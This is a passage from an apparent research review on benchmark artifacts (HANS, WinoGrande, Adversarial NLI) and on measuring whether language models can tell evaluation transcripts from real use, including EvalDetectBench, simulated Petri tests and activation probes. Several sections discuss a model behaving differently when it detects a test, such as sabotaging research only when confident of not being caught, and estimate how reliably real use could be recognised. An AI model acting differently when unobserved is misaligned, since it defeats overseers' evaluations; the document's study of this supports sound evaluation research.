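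Kaushik and colleagues ran the same experiment on SNLI, with workers editing either the premise or the hypothesis. BERT could hardly tell edited pairs from original ones, so edits don't always leave an obvious trace. BERT trained on the full SNLI data got 90.4% of the original pairs right but only 54.3% of the pairs with edited premises. A model trained on the hypotheses alone got 15.4% of the pairs with edited premises right. BERT therefore seems to have relied heavily on the hypothesis while making some use of the premise, which fits what Srikanth and Rudinger later found with RoBERTa.

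Workers can also change too little, a problem related to over-matching. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that a label often depends on several features, and that workers who rely on simple patterns may change only a few of them. For example, a worker might make every adjective in a negative review positive but leave in the complaints about the plot. In a collection of such pairs, those complaints would look as irrelevant to the label as the film's genre.

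The drop in accuracy from original to edited cases depends on who does the editing as well as on the model. Gardner and colleagues used expert edits of the same 488 test reviews, and their BERT model lost 9.6 points. The BERT model that Kaushik and colleagues trained on 19,000 reviews started from almost the same accuracy, 93.2%, and lost 4.9 points on the crowd workers' edits.

Winograd schemas are an older form of the same idea. They come in pairs, such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large" and the same sentence ending in "small". The model must decide whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase, and the answer changes with the final word. A model that relies only on the words the two sentences share will give the same answer to both and get one wrong.

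Twins and contrast sets protect against cues in the text that stays the same, but much less against cues in the edit, which can still give the answer away. In one pair, lions ate zebras because "they" were either predators or meaty. "Predators" occurs more often near "lions" than near "zebras", so a model could correctly choose lions as the meaning of "they" from the association alone. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) reports that earlier researchers had found word associations of this kind in 13.5% of the original Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 problems written by experts.

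### Cases where a rule of thumb fails

An evaluator can also guess what rule a model follows and write new cases where that rule gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) did this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* for models trained on MultiNLI. They suspected that the models labelled a hypothesis as true whenever all its words appeared in the premise. For the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", this rule gives the right answer if the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" but the wrong one if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

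McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 examples in the MultiNLI training data that fitted the rule and 261 that contradicted it, so a model following the rule would be right on 89% of these examples. Many of the exceptions were also easy to recognise from other cues, such as a "not" in the premise.

Their test set, HANS, covers this rule and two narrower versions of it. The first is that a premise implies any unbroken run of its words, and the second is that it implies any complete grammatical unit inside it. For each of the three rules, the researchers wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, or 30,000 in all.

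HANS tests whether models follow the rule that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. The four models tested, including BERT, were almost always right when the rule gave the correct answer. When it didn't, they mostly scored below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. Averaged over the whole set, such a model would seem to be guessing. BERT was about 84% accurate on MultiNLI, but on HANS it wrongly judged every time that a sentence like "The doctor saw the lawyer" implies "The lawyer saw the doctor". It didn't always follow the rule, however, and was right in 49% of cases where the hypothesis repeated a clause that came after "if" or a similar word.

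Crowd workers also found HANS harder than MultiNLI. They averaged 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in another study, while three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the rule was right (75%) or wrong (77%), so difficulty alone would not explain why the models failed only when the rule was wrong.

These scores are good evidence that the models relied on something like the rule, but much weaker evidence about what BERT could do. Other research had found that BERT could tell subjects from objects well enough to make verbs agree. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS and no worse on MultiNLI. Part of the gain may have come from memorising templates. When the researchers left some kinds of sentence out of the extra training data, BERT handled some of these well. But it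 got 0% on hypotheses that followed from passive premises, probably because all the passive premises left in the extra data had hypotheses that did not follow.

A low HANS score is not an estimate of a model's error rate in ordinary use, because the cases HANS tests may rarely come up there. Few people write sentences like "The lawyer by the actor ran", and if sentences in use resemble those in MultiNLI, a model that fails on every exception to the rule will still have a low error rate. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, accept that cases written by experts are useful for diagnosing particular failures, but think them a poor basis for a broad benchmark, because researchers tend to write about the phenomena they already study. McCoy and colleagues wanted to diagnose whether the models had learned to draw inferences, and for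 that purpose a rare case that separates inference from word-matching is more useful than many common ones that don't.

### Filtering out the easy cases

HANS depends on somebody guessing the rule. Sakaguchi and colleagues wanted a method that needed no guess, because they believed that people cannot write thousands of problems without unconsciously repeating themselves. For WinoGrande, crowd workers wrote about 38,000 pairs of twin sentences in the style of Winograd schemas. Other workers checked the resulting 77,000 problems, and about 53,000 passed. An algorithm called AFLite then removed the easy ones:

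1. Train RoBERTa on 6,000 of the problems and discard them. Use the trained model to convert each of the remaining 47,000 problems into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
2. Train 64 simple linear classifiers to predict the answer from the embedding, each on a different random selection of 10,000 problems.
3. Score each problem by how often it was answered correctly by the classifiers that had not trained on it.
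4. Remove the 500 problems with the highest scores, provided that they score at least 0.75.
5. Repeat from step 2 until fewer than 500 problems qualify for removal or fewer than 10,000 are left.

This left 12,282 problems. People got 94.0% of them right, and the best model got 79.1%, although models had reached around 90% on a version of the original challenge. Sakaguchi and colleagues took this as a sign that researchers were probably overestimating machine common sense.

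The filter removes easy problems, whether they are easy because of a cue or because RoBERTa has learned something relevant. It removed a pair about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks, because it found "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues regard this as a bias, since a model can match the positive word "exciting" to the thing the monkey loved. But a person would probably reason similarly, that animals play with things they find exciting. Some of the fall from 90% to 79.1% may come from removing fair questions that a 2019 model could already answer.

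The filter also split up many of the twins. According to Sakaguchi and colleagues, about a third of the remaining problems have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half. Twins protect against cues in the text they share, and a problem without its twin loses that protection. The 2022 paper adds that many of the remaining sentences do not meet the rules for Winograd schemas.

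### Writing against a live model

People can also select adversarial test cases as they write them. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each crowd worker a short passage and a target label, such as "definitely correct". The worker wrote a hypothesis that fit the label and immediately saw a model's prediction. If the prediction matched the label, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If it didn't, the worker explained why the example might have fooled the model, and two other people checked the label, with a third settling any disagreement. The test sets contain only examples that fooled the model and passed this check.

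The researchers did this three times. BERT was the opponent in the first round. For the second, they used RoBERTa models trained on data that included the first-round examples, and they trained new opponents the same way for the third.

The BERT model from the first round scored 0% on the first-round test set because the set consists of its mistakes, so the score doesn't measure its ability. On all the examples workers wrote to fool it in that round, BERT gave the intended label about 70% of the time. If recognising entailment were a capability of concern, the 0% would be badly misleading. Scores for other models are more informative. RoBERTa, trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI, scored 47.6% on the first-round set, where guessing would give 33%.

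Human checking was essential because about half of the model's apparent errors in the second round were doubtful. The model's label differed from the writer's on 16.6% of the examples, but the checkers confirmed that the model was wrong on only 8.1% of all examples.

If an evaluator keeps only the examples where a model disagrees with the label, the share that are mislabelled rises as the model gets more accurate. Suppose 5% of the candidate examples in a two-label task have the wrong label, and a model gets the true answer 90% of the time. It will disagree with the label on 9.5% of examples because it is wrong (0.95 × 0.10) and on 4.5% because the label is wrong (0.05 × 0.90). About 32% of the examples kept (4.5/14) will therefore be mislabelled. With a model that is right 98% of the time, the share rises to about 72%.

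### Is selection fair to the selecting model?

Bowman and Dahl object that adversarial selection rewards models for making different mistakes rather than fewer. Suppose two models each get 90% of cases right and their errors are independent. On a test set made of the first model's mistakes, the first scores 0% and the second 90%. Researchers could raise a model's ranking just by making its mistakes differ from the selecting model's, because the test set leaves out the cases the selecting model got right. They add that selection can remove cases that test skills the task requires but the selecting model has already mastered, so the test no longer covers the whole task.

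Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested these worries in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They adapted AFLite to filter only evaluation data, then filtered four datasets with each of 18 models in turn and ran all 18 on every filtered set. Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI evaluation set, but none exceeded 45% on the version filtered with the strongest model.

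The rankings depended considerably on which model did the filtering. When the filter used the same pretrained model as the one being tested, that model usually dropped several places and never rose. Stronger filters also left more cases whose labels the original annotators had disagreed about, as the calculation above predicts. Some of those cases are probably mislabelled, but others may be ambiguous or just hard, and Phang and colleagues could not tell which.

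They partly defend adversarial selection. If a filter leaves only very hard cases, most models will be close to guessing, so their ranking will probably be noisy. Cases on which people disagree can be useful if the evaluator scores a model on predicting the spread of human answers rather than a single label. Filtering with several models at once might also be fairer to each of them, though it would not remove the excess of disputed cases. They conclude that adversarial selection can still work, but that nobody should judge a test's difficulty by the score of the model used to select its cases.

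Nie and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. In the second and third rounds, they trained several RoBERTa models from different random starting points and picked one at random for each attempt, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single model. The RoBERTa models still scored about 20% on those test sets. Nie and colleagues conclude that the writers found weaknesses common to that class of model.

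This answers the worry about one trained model, but all the opponents in those rounds started from the same pretrained RoBERTa, and Phang and colleagues found the penalty at the level of the pretrained model. The scores in *Adversarial NLI* are consistent with that finding. After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa beat XLNet, a model with a different design, by 73.8% to 67.6% on the set written against BERT, and was also slightly better on SNLI and MultiNLI. On the two sets written against RoBERTa, XLNet led by 50.7% to 48.9% and by 48.3% to 44.4%. This is only one pair of models, but the reversal is what one would expect if the selection had penalised RoBERTa.

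Gardner and colleagues avoid the problem by having experts write their edits without watching a model's answers, though an expert may first try a few edits on a model to see which phenomena deserve attention. Bowman and Dahl criticize adversarial selection but call this use of experts to supplement a crowdsourced test set promising. They also see a place for occasional competitions in which people try to find valid cases that each of several systems gets wrong, since people then search for every system's own mistakes.

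### Scores of later models

Later models have closed most of the gap with humans on WinoGrande. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* reports 91.2% for a system called UNICORN, close to the human 94%, but comments that there had been little progress in common-sense reasoning. *WinoWhat* (2025), which introduces paraphrased versions of WinoGrande sentences, lists published results for more general language models. They range from 66.6% for Pythia 12B to 87.5% for GPT-4, with the largest LLaMA 2 at 80.2% and Gemma 2 27B at 83.7%.

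These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the systems of 2025 and 2026. The scores are also averages over single problems, so they don't show whether a gap between original and edited cases remains. If every problem still had its twin, a model with 87.5% accuracy could have got both twins right in anywhere from 75% to 87.5% of pairs. AFLite removed only the patterns that simple classifiers could find in the embeddings of a 2019 model. A newer model could score higher because it found other patterns, saw the published answers in training, or is better at common-sense reasoning. Distinguishing these explanations would require results for the same current model on both versions of each case, ideally with newly written edits.

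## Comparisons of test transcripts with transcripts from real use

Outside researchers usually can't read a commercial model's activations, so they test its evaluation awareness by showing it a transcript of a conversation or of an agent's actions and asking whether the transcript came from a test. The model that answers is called the judge. The cases of interest are transcripts of benchmark runs, and the contrast cases are transcripts from real use.

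### The 2025 benchmark and its human baselines

Needham, Edkins and colleagues built a large benchmark of this kind in 2025 for *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. According to *EvalDetectBench*, it has 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, and the best of nine frontier models had an AUROC of 0.83. Half of the transcripts are chats, and the rest are agentic, meaning that a model uses tools to carry out a task. Each half contains equal numbers of tests and real uses. In The Decoder's news report on the study, *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 on agentic transcripts, while the best models scored 0.71 to 0.77 on chats.

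Later accounts differ on how well people tell test transcripts from real ones. Two human reviewers judged the same transcripts, and The Decoder reports AUROCs of 0.81 for chats and 0.996 for agentic transcripts. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open models on the 500 chats and give a human baseline of 0.819 for them in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. Some accounts give a human figure of about 0.92, which probably covers both kinds of transcript together. On chats alone, the models scored lower than people. Comparing the best model's overall 0.83 with the human 0.819 for chats would wrongly suggest that the model did better.

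Some of the cues were conspicuous. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* mentions testing terminology, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal exchanges. The Decoder reports that models also pointed to artificial web pages, and that the strongest ones named particular benchmarks, such as MMLU. A model that remembers MMLU can recognise its questions without knowing what tests generally look like, and might well fail to recognise a new test.

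### A newer benchmark with 746 transcripts

*EvalDetectBench* updates this approach with 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts of real use. The test transcripts come from 29 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, where an agent fixes software bugs, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The transcripts of real use include coding sessions that users donated, public chatbot conversations and shared chat links. The researchers reran the agentic tests with each judge, so every judge saw test transcripts that included its own work.

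A judge answers up to five closed questions about each transcript, and the transcript's score, P(eval), is the share of "test" answers. The researchers prefer the AUROC to the average score because a question that mentions evaluation may prompt more "test" answers. If this raises every score equally, the AUROC stays the same because it depends only on how the transcripts rank. The researchers acknowledge that some scores might rise more than others, which would change the AUROC too.

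The 12 judges' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. All 12 models came out by March 2026, so later ones may well do better.

The average P(eval) can look more alarming than the AUROC because judges often call real use a test as well. Three leading judges gave a group of the benchmarks an average P(eval) above 0.83, but in a separate experiment with real coding sessions and only two questions, the average was about 0.5. The Decoder reports that the models in the 2025 benchmark also tended to call real use a test.

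Even a moderate AUROC could be useful to a model that misbehaves only when it isn't being tested, because it would not need to recognise every real conversation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model inclined to sabotage research might do so only when highly confident of not being caught. If the scores of tests and real transcripts follow bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier two-feature example, an AUROC of 0.89 corresponds to a gap of about 1.7 standard deviations. A model that mistook 1% of tests for real use could then recognise about 28% of real transcripts, or about 9% at an AUROC of 0.76. These figures are rough because scores built from five answers don't follow a bell curve.

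The researchers regard the AUROC as an upper bound on what a model would notice without being asked. That assumes the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

### The mix of chats and agentic transcripts

In *EvalDetectBench*, 315 of the 413 test transcripts are chats (76%), compared with 188 of the 333 real ones (56%). A rule that labeled every chat a test and every agentic transcript real would therefore do better than chance without using the transcripts' content. In a random pair of one test and one real transcript, the test is a chat and the real transcript is agentic with probability 0.763 × 0.435, or about 0.33. Both are the same type with probability 0.53, and those ties count half. The AUROC is therefore 0.33 + 0.53/2, or about 0.60.

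The same rule would score exactly 0.5 on the 2025 benchmark, where chats make up half of each group. An AUROC of 0.60 is too low to explain the judges' scores, and there is no direct evidence that any judge follows the rule. But a judge could combine the rule with other coarse differences between the sources, such as length or language.

In an extreme case, differences in composition can account for an entire score. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examined methods for predicting whether an AI agent's attempt at a task would fail. A predictor that used only the task's difficulty had an AUROC of 0.945 over all attempts. Among attempts at the same task, its AUROC was exactly 0.5, because it gave them all the same score. In measurements of evaluation awareness, comparing chats only with chats and agentic transcripts only with agentic transcripts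 would keep the mix of the two from affecting the result.

The contrast cases can also make a judge look worse than it is. The "real use" group in *EvalDetectBench* includes 20 transcripts based on Anthropic's red-team prompts, which people wrote to provoke bad behaviour, and 30 from WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests. Both groups include transcripts from another benchmark, Real Toxicity Prompts.

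A judge that called a red-team prompt a test would arguably be right, but it would be marked wrong. A judge that gave the top score to every test and to the 20 red-team transcripts, and the bottom score to all other real use, would have an AUROC of 0.97. If it treated the WildBench transcripts the same way, its AUROC would be 0.92. Labelling these transcripts as real use therefore lowers the score, while the surplus of chats among the tests may raise it.

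### Choosing the questions that give the highest score

Needham and colleagues picked five questions that worked well for one model, GPT-4.1, and asked all the other models the same questions. *EvalDetectBench* chooses questions separately for each judge from a list of 20. It sets aside a fifth of the transcripts, tries every combination of up to five questions (21,699 combinations) and keeps the one with the highest AUROC.

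With so many sets to choose from, some will do well by luck, so the researchers checked the chosen questions on other transcripts, using four of the judges. On those transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.91, Claude Opus 4.6 0.90 and GPT-5.1 0.82, all at or above their scores with the older questions. GPT-5.4 gained little. Across six judges, choosing the questions individually raised the AUROC by between 0 and 0.08.

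Selecting questions by how well they separate the two groups of transcripts makes sense for a capability of concern, because a badly chosen question could make a model seem less aware than it is. But this procedure can also select a question that directs the judge to a surface cue. The check on other transcripts doesn't catch this problem, because those transcripts came from the same benchmarks and chat collections. A question that exploits a difference between the sources would separate them too.

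For four of the six judges, the procedure chose a question that is fairly directly about style, which is whether the interaction seems to have emerged naturally, for example through "spontaneous phrasing, informal tone, or reactive follow-ups". A judge could answer it from the tone without considering why anybody started the conversation. The most frequently chosen question, used for five judges, is whether the interaction mainly benefits someone who needs a task done or someone assessing the model, which is closer to a question about purpose.

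Different questions about the same transcripts can produce very different answers. On SWE-bench and GDPval, a benchmark of office work, GPT-5.4 gave measuring its performance as the motivation at most 5% of the time, but called the same transcripts artificial more than 89% of the time when asked about their origin. These answers need not conflict, since a benchmark can consist of realistic work, but P(eval) averages them as if they measured the same thing.

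A better check would be to choose the questions using some benchmarks and chat collections, then score the judge on different ones. If the chosen questions kept their advantage, it could not come from peculiarities of the sources used to choose them. The advantage might still depend on cues that most benchmarks share, such as formal language.

### The model that wrote the transcript

Transcripts of real use contain replies from many models, and how test-like a transcript seems depends partly on which model wrote the replies. *EvalDetectBench* had six models judge real coding sessions from all six, with about 50 sessions for each of the 36 pairs of judge and writing model. Every judge rated the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. Those sessions had an average P(eval) of 0.41, compared with 0.53 for sessions with GPT models and 0.60 for sessions with Gemini models.

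To measure the effect, the researchers broke each score into parts:

score = overall average + effect of the writing model + effect of the judge + effect of the combination + remainder

They then calculated how much of the variance in scores each part explained:

| Part | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Writing model | 11.25% |
| Judge | 27.08% |
| Combination of the two | 3.21% |
| Remainder | 58.47% |

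All the sessions were real, so the researchers argue that the writing model should have explained none of the variance. That is slightly too strict, because people may bring different tasks to different models, and some tasks may look more like tests. The researchers tested this by cutting each conversation down to the user's first message and one reply. The conversations from Claude users looked the most test-like when the judges wrote the replies themselves, but the least test-like with the original replies. The researchers conclude that the effect comes mainly from the models' writing style.

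The reversal is good evidence that style matters. But the writing model explained only 2.8% of the variance in these shortened conversations with the original replies, so the experiment provides little evidence about the larger effect in full sessions.

The effect changes how hard the contrast cases are. If a judge rates GPT's real sessions as more test-like than Claude's, it will get a lower AUROC on a collection with many GPT sessions. The choice of collection can also change which of two judges scores higher.

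A judge could also use its own writing as a cue, because the agentic tests contain its own replies while the real transcripts mostly contain other models' replies. In the crossed experiment, judges scoring real sessions gave an average of 0.498 to models from their own family and 0.521 to the rest, so they seem to have made little use of this cue.

### Why regenerating replies did not help

Researchers at OpenAI had proposed turning a real conversation into a test by removing the last reply and having the model under study write a new one. If most of the writing model's influence lay in that reply, this would remove most of the effect. *EvalDetectBench* tried it with different numbers of messages, which the judge replaced with its own:

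| Final messages replaced | Variance explained by the original writing model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.25% |
| 1 | 11.31% |
| 3 | 10.18% |
| 5 | 8.39% |
| 9 | 9.86% |

The effect hardly fell. The earlier replies and the user's requests stayed in place. A new reply also has to continue work that the original model began, so that model probably still has some influence on what the judge writes.

The researchers recommend using real transcripts from the judge's own model family. A model that has not yet been released has no such transcripts of its own, and evaluators may not have any from a close relative either. For these cases, they offer a statistical correction:

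1. Sort the real transcripts into groups by the family of the writing model and by whether they are chats or agentic.
2. Express each score as a number of standard deviations above or below its group's average.
3. Convert that number back into a score, using the average and standard deviation of the judge's scores for its own family.
4. Add 90% of the original score to 10% of the converted one.

Suppose GPT chats average 0.6 and the judge's own family averages 0.4, both with a standard deviation of 0.3. A GPT chat that scored 0.9 is one standard deviation above its group's average, so step 3 gives it 0.7 and step 4 gives it 0.88. The average for GPT chats falls from 0.60 to 0.58, so nine tenths of the gap between the two groups remains. The researchers kept the correction this weak because some groups are too small to have reliable averages.

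The judges' AUROCs rose by 0.03 to 0.07, which is surprising for such a small adjustment. The researchers point out that the corrected AUROCs are closer to those from tests that used only the judge's own family. But ties could explain part of the rise. A judge with five questions can give only six different scores, so many test and real transcripts probably tie at the top score. The correction changes only the real transcripts' scores, and lowering one even slightly turns a tie, which counts as half a point, into a full point. If 10% of all pairs were tied at the top and the correction broke every tie, the AUROC would rise by 0.05.

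This would also explain why the strength of the correction hardly mattered. As the researchers increased the weight in step 4 from zero to 5%, the rank correlation between the corrected results and the own-family results rose from 0.83 to 0.89, then stayed level up to about 45%. With six judges, that rise is equivalent to two neighbours in the ranking swapping places. The 0.76 to 0.89 range for the 12 judges is uncorrected, so this adjustment doesn't affect it.

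### Choosing between a simulation and the real thing

A judge can also compare a test transcript with one from real use and pick out the test. If the pairs are random, the share it gets right estimates the same quantity as an AUROC. Researchers who build simulated tests often report the realism win rate instead, which is the share of pairs in which the judge finds the simulation more realistic. A rate of 50% means the judge can't tell simulated transcripts from real ones, and a rate of 10% means it spots the simulation nine times out of ten.

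Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute used side-by-side comparisons to check simulated tests of coding agents. They started with the institute's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model summarised what each user had wanted, and the researchers recreated those tasks in a version of Petri they had modified to imitate Claude Code's instructions and tools. In Petri, one model, the auditor, plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's actions.

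When the tasks were matched this way, most judges picked out the simulation less often than they would have by chance. The best judge, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. All the judges did better when the simulations instead gave the model an opportunity to sabotage safety research.

Souly and colleagues distinguish between suspicion caused by the task and suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment, such as implausible tool results. A model might be suspicious of a high-stakes task because people rarely give it one. They argue that this suspicion need not invalidate a test if the same tasks also occur in real use, because the model would be equally suspicious there.

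The near-chance scores suggest that those models found the simulated environment fairly convincing. But scores below chance may mean that some judges noticed a real difference and misread it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced all the real transcripts, while each judge had produced its own simulated ones, so the writing model also varied.

### Making simulated tests more lifelike

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make Petri's simulations harder to recognise. Before each of the auditor's actions, a copy of the tested model criticises a draft for anything that looks artificial. The auditor revises the draft, and another copy of the tested model picks the more lifelike version. The main version of the method starts with four drafts, puts each through two rounds of revision, and chooses among the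 results in a knockout. Over about 149 test scenarios, the win rates against 40 real transcripts rose for all four models:

| Tested model, also the judge | Ordinary simulation | Revised simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The gains are real progress, but Claude Opus 4.8 still spotted the revised simulation in 93% of pairs.

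Because the judge is a copy of the model that criticised and selected the drafts, the method might remove only what that model detects. Ahlqvist and colleagues checked this in coding scenarios by having GPT-5.5 judge the tests of Claude Opus 4.8 and vice versa. The revised simulations still beat the ordinary ones, although the rates changed.

The revisions also changed what the scenarios tested. In one scenario, the model is a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. The ordinary version stated this outright in the instructions, while the revised version read like normal shop software. With GPT-5.5, a rating of how faithfully the auditor followed its assigned scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1. This is similar to over-matching, because removing every sign of a test may also remove the situation the test was meant to create. The win rates still rose on the scenarios that the auditor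 continued to follow closely, so departures from the assigned scenarios do not explain the whole gain.

### Using real deployment material

The study builds on work by Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), who gave the auditor system prompts and tool definitions from real deployments. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that the judges in that work found 95% of Petri's simulations less realistic than the real transcripts they were paired with. The new study took the wording of its side-by-side question and 20 real chats from the earlier work.

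Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran the tested model inside the actual software of a coding agent, such as Claude Code, while the auditor still simulated the user and the tool results. In 24 coding scenarios, this raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Claude Opus 4.8.

The judges may have recognised Claude Code's standard text and taken it as a sign of real use, so the researchers removed the added system prompts, tool definitions and reminders from the transcripts and repeated the comparison. Most of the models still rated these simulations as more realistic than ordinary ones. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the advantage disappeared, so its earlier improvement seems to have depended on the added text. This check covered only the coding scenarios, so it does not apply to the rises from 10% to 26% and from 2% to 7%, which came from revising the auditor's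 actions in the larger set of scenarios.

The researchers also repeated Souly and colleagues' task matching with 50 real Claude Code sessions from another organisation. Even with the better of the two methods, the simulations won fewer than 20% of comparisons when Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge. These models could therefore usually tell a simulation from a real session even when both involved the same task. The earlier study's results were near chance, but it used different models, sessions and question wording, so it isn't clear which of these differences explains the gap.

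Matching the tasks made the simulations easier to recognise, probably because differences between tasks had hidden differences in the environment. When the researchers compared each revised simulation with all 50 real sessions, instead of only the one with the same task, the simulations won 33% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge and 27% with Claude Opus 4.8. In the two-feature example, the original classifier also did better on pairs with identical layouts than on groups that only had the same distribution of layouts.

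Other groups start from real transcripts and add as little simulation as possible. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe one method, LURE, that replays real agent sessions and adds a test prompt at the end. In another method, from OpenAI, a new model continues real conversations, and its rates of evaluation awareness were close to those in ordinary traffic. Both methods leave fewer signs of a test, but they work best for situations that already arise in real use, which may exclude some of the most worrying scenarios.

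### Whether using a cue counts as being able to tell

Devbunova holds that sensitivity to format is not evaluation awareness, and that evaluators have to control for the usual structure of benchmarks before claiming to have found awareness. *EvalDetectBench* defines evaluation awareness as the capability to distinguish evaluation from deployment, by whatever means. Under that definition, a model that sees lettered answer options and correctly concludes that it is in a test has the capability.

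Devbunova expects benchmark structure and evaluation to keep occurring together because of how people build benchmarks. She gives this as a reason to distrust the scores, but it also means a model could continue using the structure to recognise tests.

One GDPval transcript shows how hard it can be to separate a cue from evidence of purpose. The user asks for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet and mentions that the final message will be graded. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both called the transcript artificial because of the grading. GPT-5.4 called it practical because real work also gets reviewed. A person would surely consider the mention of grading, and it would be odd to call a model unaware for doing the same.

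Both sides can agree that some cues shouldn't count. One is the identity of the model that wrote the replies. When a company tests its own model, that model writes the replies in both the tests and real use, so its identity can't help distinguish them. Another is the surplus of chats among the tests in *EvalDetectBench*, which reflects what its researchers collected. A judge that gained from either cue would be no better at recognising tests outside the benchmark, so its score would overstate the capability under either definition.

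It is harder to decide whether to remove cues that also appear in real tests, such as lettered options, submission tools or implausible tool results. The choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the worry is that models behave differently on current benchmarks, the cues should stay in the transcripts, because those benchmarks contain them and removing them would understate the problem. If the evaluator plans to write tests that look like ordinary use, a score that depends on the old layout is weak evidence of whether a model would recognise the new tests.

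A model that relies on format to recognize tests would mistake a student's pasted multiple-choice question for a test, and a test written as a casual message for real use. A model that worked out the prompt's purpose from other evidence would make fewer of these mistakes. Nayan and colleagues found that scores dropped on prompts where format and purpose varied separately, so many of the open models they tested probably relied on format.

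## Experiments that cross prompt format with evaluation purpose

Earlier studies had found signs of evaluation awareness in models' activations. To check whether these signs depended on format, Devbunova built a set of prompts that varied format and purpose separately. Nayan and colleagues later used the set to test what models answer when asked directly.

### The probe results under test

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues built probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. To make their preferred probe, they paired short questions, such as whether the model was aware that it was being evaluated, with the answers "yes" and "no". At each of the model's 80 layers, they took the difference in average activations between the two answers as a direction, and used it to score 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half labelled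 as testing and half as deployment. The best layer had an AUROC of 0.816.

Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.584, and the number of special characters gave 0.598. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation and was not simply exploiting spurious correlations. They did see some errors that suggested otherwise. For example, the probe tended to classify real users' maths questions as tests when they resembled benchmark problems.

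In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary, Su and colleagues applied the method to 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They reported that the distance between each model's best AUROC and 0.5 grew predictably with model size. They left the Qwen models out of the main analysis because those models did not follow the trend, and linked this exception to reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions in training.

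*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested more sizes within each family and found no such trend. Among six Qwen 2.5 models, the best AUROC rose from 0.711 for the smallest to 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion, and was 0.730 for the largest. Among three Gemma 2 models, it fell steadily with size, from 0.756 to 0.586. Manek also asked the models to classify the same prompts. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest probe score, 0.873, but its own classifications were right on 50.8% of the prompts where it gave a usable answer, which is about chance.

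Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) also found a gap between probes and models' outputs in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They derived a probe direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in wording such as "You are talking to a real user" or "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In all six models, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters, the direction distinguished real users' prompts from those in MASK, an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

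The models rarely mentioned being tested. GPT-5.4 rated their reasoning on MASK prompts from 0 (no sign of awareness of being tested) to 3 (changing an answer because of it), and at least 93.9% of each model's outputs got 0. Across prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and this rating never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value. In four of the six models, a random direction reached a higher peak correlation than the probe.

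This disagreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Every prompt in the comparison came from MASK, so even a perfect test detector would have found no difference between them. The ratings also varied little, so there was little to predict. The low correlations therefore do not show that the models detected the tests without mentioning it, or that the probes were wrong.

### What the scoring prompts give away

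Nguyen, Chaudhary and Manek each scored their probes on the same 400 SAD prompts. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) reports that the test prompts in this set are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others are real users' requests. Noël trained a classifier that used only how often each of 725 words appeared, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts. Words such as "choice" and "say" pointed to a test, while "write" and "message" pointed to real use.

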